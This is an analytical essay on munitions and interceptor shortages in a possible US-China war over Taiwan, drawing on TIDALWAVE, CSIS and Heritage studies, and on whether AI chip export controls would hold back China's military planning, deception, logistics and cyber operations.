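The main American weapon for sinking ships from a safe distance is the LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile that aircraft carry. In one scenario in TIDALWAVE, a Heritage Foundation simulation of a war between the United States and China, American forces needed 880 LRASMs in five days (Greenway, Gustafson and Fein 2026, *Chapter 7*). The report estimates that this is three to four times the likely stock, which implies a stock of 220 to 290 missiles. At 176 a day, it would last less than two days.

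An earlier war game found much the same shortage but a better result for the United States. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) played out a Chinese invasion in 2026 two dozen times. The American side used up its stock of about 450 LRASMs in roughly the first week, yet the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most rounds, with heavy losses of ships and aircraft. Submarines and bombers with other weapons kept sinking ships after the LRASMs ran out.

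TIDALWAVE's results are more pessimistic, partly because it covers a longer war. Its four scenarios differ in how much pressure each side applies (Greenway and Gustafson 2026, *Executive Summary*). Each lasts 365 days, with major combat from day 30. The simulation assumes no nuclear weapons, no new bases and no growth in either force. The pace of operations follows a script, so simulated commanders do not slow down to save missiles, as American commanders apparently did over Iran. Greenway and Gustafson therefore present the simulation as a way to find weaknesses, not as a forecast. It also leaves out much of what allies could contribute, although the researchers judge, with low confidence, that allies would not change the outcome.

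In the most intense of these scenarios, China destroys American aircraft and ships so quickly that some munitions go unused, so a larger missile stock would add little. When more aircraft and ships survive, they use up the missiles. Faster targeting would add little in either case.

Better choice of targets could still greatly increase the effect of a limited stock of missiles. Suppose the United States has 250 LRASMs, it takes four to sink a ship, and 60 of the 300 ships in the strait carry most of the tanks and troops. Missiles fired at random would sink about 62 ships, including only about 12 of the important ones. If analysts could identify all 60, the same missiles could sink every one. Real staff would do much better than random, so the gain from AI labour would be smaller than fivefold. If they already chose correctly half the time, perfect identification would roughly double the number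 of important ships sunk. Achieving the same gain without better targeting would take about another 250 missiles, which factories could not produce during the battle.

### Defending the bases

*Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (Fein 2026), a Heritage Foundation study, estimates how many interceptors American bases within range of China's missiles would need. Fein takes public estimates of China's missile stock, assigns a number of interceptors to each type of missile and adds 30% for wartime confusion. He assigns three to each ballistic missile, based on the first four days of the Iran war, when the United States and its partners fired about 1,738 interceptors at 565 ballistic missiles and 57 cruise missiles.

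| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Needed against China's whole missile stock | 19,370 | 5,525 |
| Saved for every 10% of Chinese missiles that need no interception | 1,937 | 552 |
| Saved by firing fewer interceptors at each missile | 4,225 | 2,405 |
| Needed if everything goes well | 7,082 | 1,394 |
| In stock (Fein's estimate) | 1,500 | 200 |

Even if everything went well, the United States would have only about a fifth of the Patriot interceptors and a seventh of the THAAD interceptors it needed. That case assumes that half of China's missiles never need interception, that batteries fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, and that warships use some of their own interceptors to protect bases.

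The requirement of 19,370 Patriots is a worst case, because China would keep some missiles in reserve, and others would fail or fly at undefended targets. Fein also has low to medium confidence in the Patriot figures, because they depend on poor estimates of China's cruise missiles. Even if China had half as many cruise missiles as estimated, there would still be far too few Patriots. The study covers only missiles, so an attack that also used cheap drones would add to the demand on other defences.

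Better software alone could not stop a large Chinese missile attack on Guam. Fein calculates that 12% of China's intermediate-range ballistic missiles would use up all 200 THAAD interceptors if three were fired at each missile, which implies a Chinese stock of about 550. China has enough launchers to fire 55% of them, or roughly 300, at once. Even if perfect fire control let every THAAD interceptor destroy a missile, about 100 missiles would get past THAAD in the first attack. Ships near the island could stop some of those with SM-3 interceptors, but would then have fewer left to protect the fleet.

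AI workers could reduce the damage from missiles that get through defences by planning how to spread aircraft over more airfields, when to move them and which runway to repair first. If a missile destroys two parked aircraft instead of six, the force keeps four more without firing an interceptor. But the island still needs other places to park the aircraft, and crews and fuel to operate them there.

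China would have to defend its own ports and airfields only if the United States chose to strike the mainland. Such strikes would be the best way to conserve American interceptors, but they would draw on a stock of long-range missiles that the Iran war depleted and would raise the risk of nuclear war.

### Would low stocks invite an attack?

Some American officials doubt that, in the near term, the United States could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in April that he saw no "real cost" to deterrence so far. Park and Cancian of CSIS are more worried about depleted missile stocks, but suggest that American combat experience may deter China until the stocks recover.

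Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* agrees that the United States needs more missiles, but argues that there is no known minimum stockpile below which deterrence fails. The chance that a type of weapon destroys its target can easily turn out 50% higher or lower than planners expect. Nobody knows how long the war would last, either. Taiwan and its partners might defeat an invasion in a week, while a blockade could bring months of less intense fighting.

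The commentary names four uncertainties that an attacker would also have to weigh:

- who strikes first, and how well the strike works
- whether satellites, radars, cables and data links survive
- whether the war spreads or becomes nuclear
- which side gives in first to economic pressure, for example from an oil blockade of China or a Chinese embargo on rare earths and medicines

This is a good argument about deterrence, because a Chinese leader who knew that the United States had only 200 THAADs would still not know whether an invasion would succeed. It is less reassuring about a long war, since Fein's most favourable case leaves a shortage far larger than a 50% error in interceptor performance could explain. The two views are compatible if a short war is a gamble for China and a long one would exhaust American stocks first.

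More AI workers might reduce some of these uncertainties. A staff with thousands of AI planners could simulate a first strike many times and find the weak points in its own plan, which might make an attacker more confident, perhaps wrongly. The staff could not learn from these simulations how an American president would respond.

### Fuel and reloading

More AI workers could help plan supply, which uses no missiles and is difficult in the Pacific. TIDALWAVE finds that fuel limits how long surviving American forces can keep fighting, and that a large fleet runs short of it soonest. Warships must also leave the fight for weeks to reload at a pier.

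Greenway and colleagues estimate that the navy needs 35 to 40 oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea, which is 15 to 20 more than it has. They assume good planning, forward stockpiles, protected times for reloading and access to allied ports. Without these, the navy would need 55 or 60 oilers, and fuel would still arrive too late at the peak of the fighting. Planning and preparation together therefore reduce the need by about 20 ships. AI labour could supply much of the planning, but the navy would still be short of oilers, and Japan would still decide whether to open its ports.

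China would fight much closer to home, so its fuel and ammunition would travel a shorter distance. Its tightest limits are probably landing ships and usable ports on Taiwan, since an army ashore needs supplies every day. China's fuel lasts well in several TIDALWAVE scenarios, but only because TIDALWAVE assumes that the United States would not attack China's strategic oil reserve. TIDALWAVE also estimates that strikes on factories and stockpiles could leave China unable to sustain intense air combat beyond 90 days, or naval combat beyond 120 to 140 days.

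### Deception could save more interceptors than factories can build

Deception may be the best use of extra AI labour in defending bases. A Chinese missile that hits a decoy or an empty field needs no interceptor. By Fein's figures, if 10% of China's missiles went to worthless targets, the United States would need 1,937 fewer Patriot interceptors, which is more than its entire stock and equal to about three years of current production. It would also need 552 fewer THAAD interceptors, or nearly six years of production.

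Decoys save interceptors only if the defenders can tell that a missile is heading for a decoy and hold their fire. The decoys must also be convincing. Inflatable aircraft are cheap, but runways cannot move, and China already knows where they are because it has photographed every American base in the region many times. AI planners would help most with things that move, such as aircraft, launchers and ships.

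China can use decoys too, and the United States has more to gain from identifying targets correctly because it has fewer missiles. Firing 250 LRASMs at Chinese decoys would use up roughly the whole American stock. If China fired 250 missiles at American decoys, it would lose less than 2% of an arsenal that The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China* puts at about 2,700 ballistic missiles and 11,000 cruise missiles, though only some of these can hit ships.

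### Chips on one side, factories on the other

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips instead. It projected 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. That is a lead of about three to one, but American chips are faster on average, so the lead in compute is larger.

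In several physical inputs, China has the lead.

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, end of 2025 (projected) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
| Shipbuilding capacity, tons a year | Under 100,000 | About 23 million |
| Long-range cruise missiles | About 4,200 Tomahawks and JASSMs left after the spring fighting with Iran | About 11,000 of all types |
| Regional ballistic missiles | Few | About 2,700 |

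The shipbuilding figures come from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that became public in 2023. Most of China's capacity is used to build merchant ships, so China cannot necessarily build warships 200 times as fast. But the same yards could repair damaged ships and replace lost ferries and freighters, and a country that starts a long war with large shipyards has a great advantage over one that must first build them.

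Missile stocks are also hard to compare. UNIAN reports an American intelligence count of 3,450 Chinese missiles in 2025, which probably leaves out most cruise missiles carried by ships and aircraft. China does not publish how many missiles or military drones it builds each year, and the size of a stock is a poor guide to how fast factories could replace it. The Star's *Why US Himars missile shortfalls raise stakes for a potential Taiwan Strait* (2026) describes China's defence industry as apparently working faster than usual. China also dominates the supply of parts for small drones.

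The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Unveils "TIDALWAVE"* reports that, in its simulation, critical American munitions start to run out after 5 to 7 days and are gone after 35 to 40 in most scenarios. Chinese stocks in the simulation start to run down after 20 to 30 days, but substitutes keep China supplied for months. CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* warns that a rival with more factories might conclude it can drain American stocks as Iran did.

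So China, the side with fewer chips, seems to hold more of the scarce physical inputs for a war near its own coast. The United States has other advantages, including its submarines, allies and recent combat experience. It also has plenty of ordinary bombs, but they would help only after much of China's air defence had been destroyed.

The best military argument for chip controls also rests on China's large missile stock. Missiles and analysis each make the other more useful, so a force with thousands of missiles and a weak staff gains more from extra analysts than one with 250 anti-ship missiles and a strong staff. One more AI worker may therefore be worth more to China than to the United States. The United States could use chip controls to exploit this difference only if they left China with too few AI workers for the tasks that matter, and finding ships, at least, does not need many.

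### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

Purchasing documents are the best public evidence of what China's military wants chips for. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the military published over three years. The military asked for advanced American-designed AI hardware in hundreds of them.

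| Date | Request |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that can also offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations that works with DeepSeek and other large models |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100s to model radio and infrared signatures, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models |
| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20s for simulation |
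| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and comparing images |

Another document contains a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The request contradicts Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that China's military would not rely on American chips. But many other documents require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say that the documents cannot show how widely the military uses American chips.

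The requests are for small amounts of computing. Two H100s can comfortably hold a compressed model with 70 billion weights, the size of the DeepSeek model in the May request. Sixteen chips could therefore run eight instances, each serving dozens of users. Ten million core hours would occupy a machine with 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks. Even during a national shortage, a government could set aside this much computing for its military. But these are public requests from individual units, many of them for trials, and China could keep its largest military projects secret.

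Bresnick's essay for Perry World House supports the chip controls. China's military benefits from American chips by buying some through third parties and by using commercial models that Chinese firms trained on such chips. Bresnick says that combining sensor data, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions all need advanced chips, so a shortage could keep the military from using AI as widely as it wants. Because several uses of computer vision do not need advanced chips and smuggling will continue, he calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time.

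The exception for computer vision covers many uses of AI in a war over Taiwan, such as spotting ships in satellite images or steering drones towards trucks. These uses also connect most directly to China's large supply of missiles and drones.

Chip controls probably matter more through their indirect effect on commercial models. If a shortage slows a Chinese lab by a year, every military headquarters gets a weaker model, however few copies the military runs. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for one lab to match the American ones, and that it probably can in the near term. If so, the controls would have to work for years before they reduced the quality of China's military models by much.

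### Work that needs no missiles

The best argument against the bottleneck thesis is that much of a war involves no missiles. If AI workers can break into an enemy's supply network, read its archives, plan the movement of fuel or design a better weapon, their number could matter even after the missiles run out. They could also work for years before the war, so a country with seven times as many could enter it with better plans, more secure computers and more knowledge of the enemy.

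TIDALWAVE is itself an example of how AI workers can help with planning. Analysts and AI agents worked through more than 7,000 sources and produced 182,135 findings and judgments for its models of fuel and munitions. One person reading 20 sources a day would have needed about a year and a half of working days just to read them. The project still needed scarce experts, because human reviewers removed or flagged every claim they could not check. Even so, a small think tank team produced a detailed study of two countries' supply systems, and a military could study every port in Asia in the same way.

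More AI workers could also help design weapons, and the Chinese requests for signature modelling and simulation suggest that the military recognises this. A missile that is harder to detect is worth several ordinary ones. But even if AI cut design work from two years to two months, the first delivery could still be three years away because of testing and production.

Cyber operations may use more AI labour than any other task. A modern military depends on many millions of lines of code, and checking them for flaws is slow, detailed work that many AI copies can share. A successful cyberattack could delay an enemy's ships without anyone firing a weapon. Greenway and Gustafson list the databases and communications that manage China's military supplies among the country's weaknesses, and American supply networks are presumably no safer. A seven-to-one lead in AI workers could matter immediately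 in cyber operations.

More AI workers would not necessarily favour the attacker in cyber warfare. The RAND report on AI and future warfare describes attackers as having the advantage at present, because they need only one flaw while defenders must protect everything. According to ScienceBlog, RAND thinks AI could begin to reverse this by writing code with far fewer flaws.

A simple model shows why removing flaws is so effective. Suppose an attacker needs only one flaw to break in and has the same independent chance of finding each one.

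| Flaws left in the system | Chance of a break-in if the attacker finds each flaw 5% of the time | If the attacker finds each flaw 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |

If AI labour makes the attacker twice as good but lets the defender remove nine flaws in ten, the chance of a break-in falls from 99% to 65%. Installing the repairs can take years on ships and aircraft with old computers, so a war in the next few years might come before the defence has caught up. RAND also warns that AI systems can become targets, since an attacker who takes over the AI that guards a network may gain access to the whole network.

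Cyber operations also have bottlenecks. An attacker needs a way into the network, and may lose it when the other side changes a password or disconnects a machine. It cannot fully test an attack on a system it does not own. The defender's staff can often restore a service within days, so a commander would need ships and aircraft ready to exploit the disruption while it lasted. These limits make it hard to win a war with cyber operations alone, but they do not make extra labour useless the way a shortage of missiles makes extra target files useless.

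### Which tasks a chip shortage would hold back

The next table applies this to China, the country the controls are meant to restrict. Some entries are educated guesses because of military secrecy.

| Task | Scarcest input for the United States | Scarcest input for China | Would a chip shortage hold China back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding surface ships | Sensors that survive | Fast analysis | Little, since a few thousand copies may be enough |
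| Striking ships | Long-range anti-ship missiles | Fresh, reliable target positions | Little |
| Defending bases | Interceptors | Interceptors, if the United States strikes the mainland | Hardly at all |
| Resupply | Oilers and safe ports | Landing ships and ports on Taiwan | Little |
| Deception | Planning and good decoys | Planning and good decoys | Somewhat, if many units plan at once |
| Cyber operations | Skilled labour and time to install repairs | Skilled labour and time to install repairs | Yes |
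| Searching large archives of video and intercepted messages | Analysis | Analysis | Yes, if large models do the reading |
| Weapons design | Factories and testing | Simulation and combat data | Yes, over several years |
| Training the best models | Chips | Chips | Yes |

A shortage of AI workers would most constrain tasks where more work keeps producing more results. A search for flaws in software, or for patterns in ten years of recorded messages, can use almost any number of AI workers before it runs out of things to check. By contrast, an air-defence battery needs only one good answer for each incoming missile, and a fleet has a limited number of ships to find.

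These are also mostly tasks for the years before a war, when China's government would have to weigh every chip used for cyber defence or weapons design against the needs of its companies. Once the fighting started, it could take chips from civilian firms and give its military priority.

If Bresnick is right that the controls give the United States time, their military value depends on how it uses that time. CSIS expects rebuilding Tomahawk stocks to take until late 2030, so the delay would have to last at least four years to cover it, and would be wasted if the missiles did not arrive.
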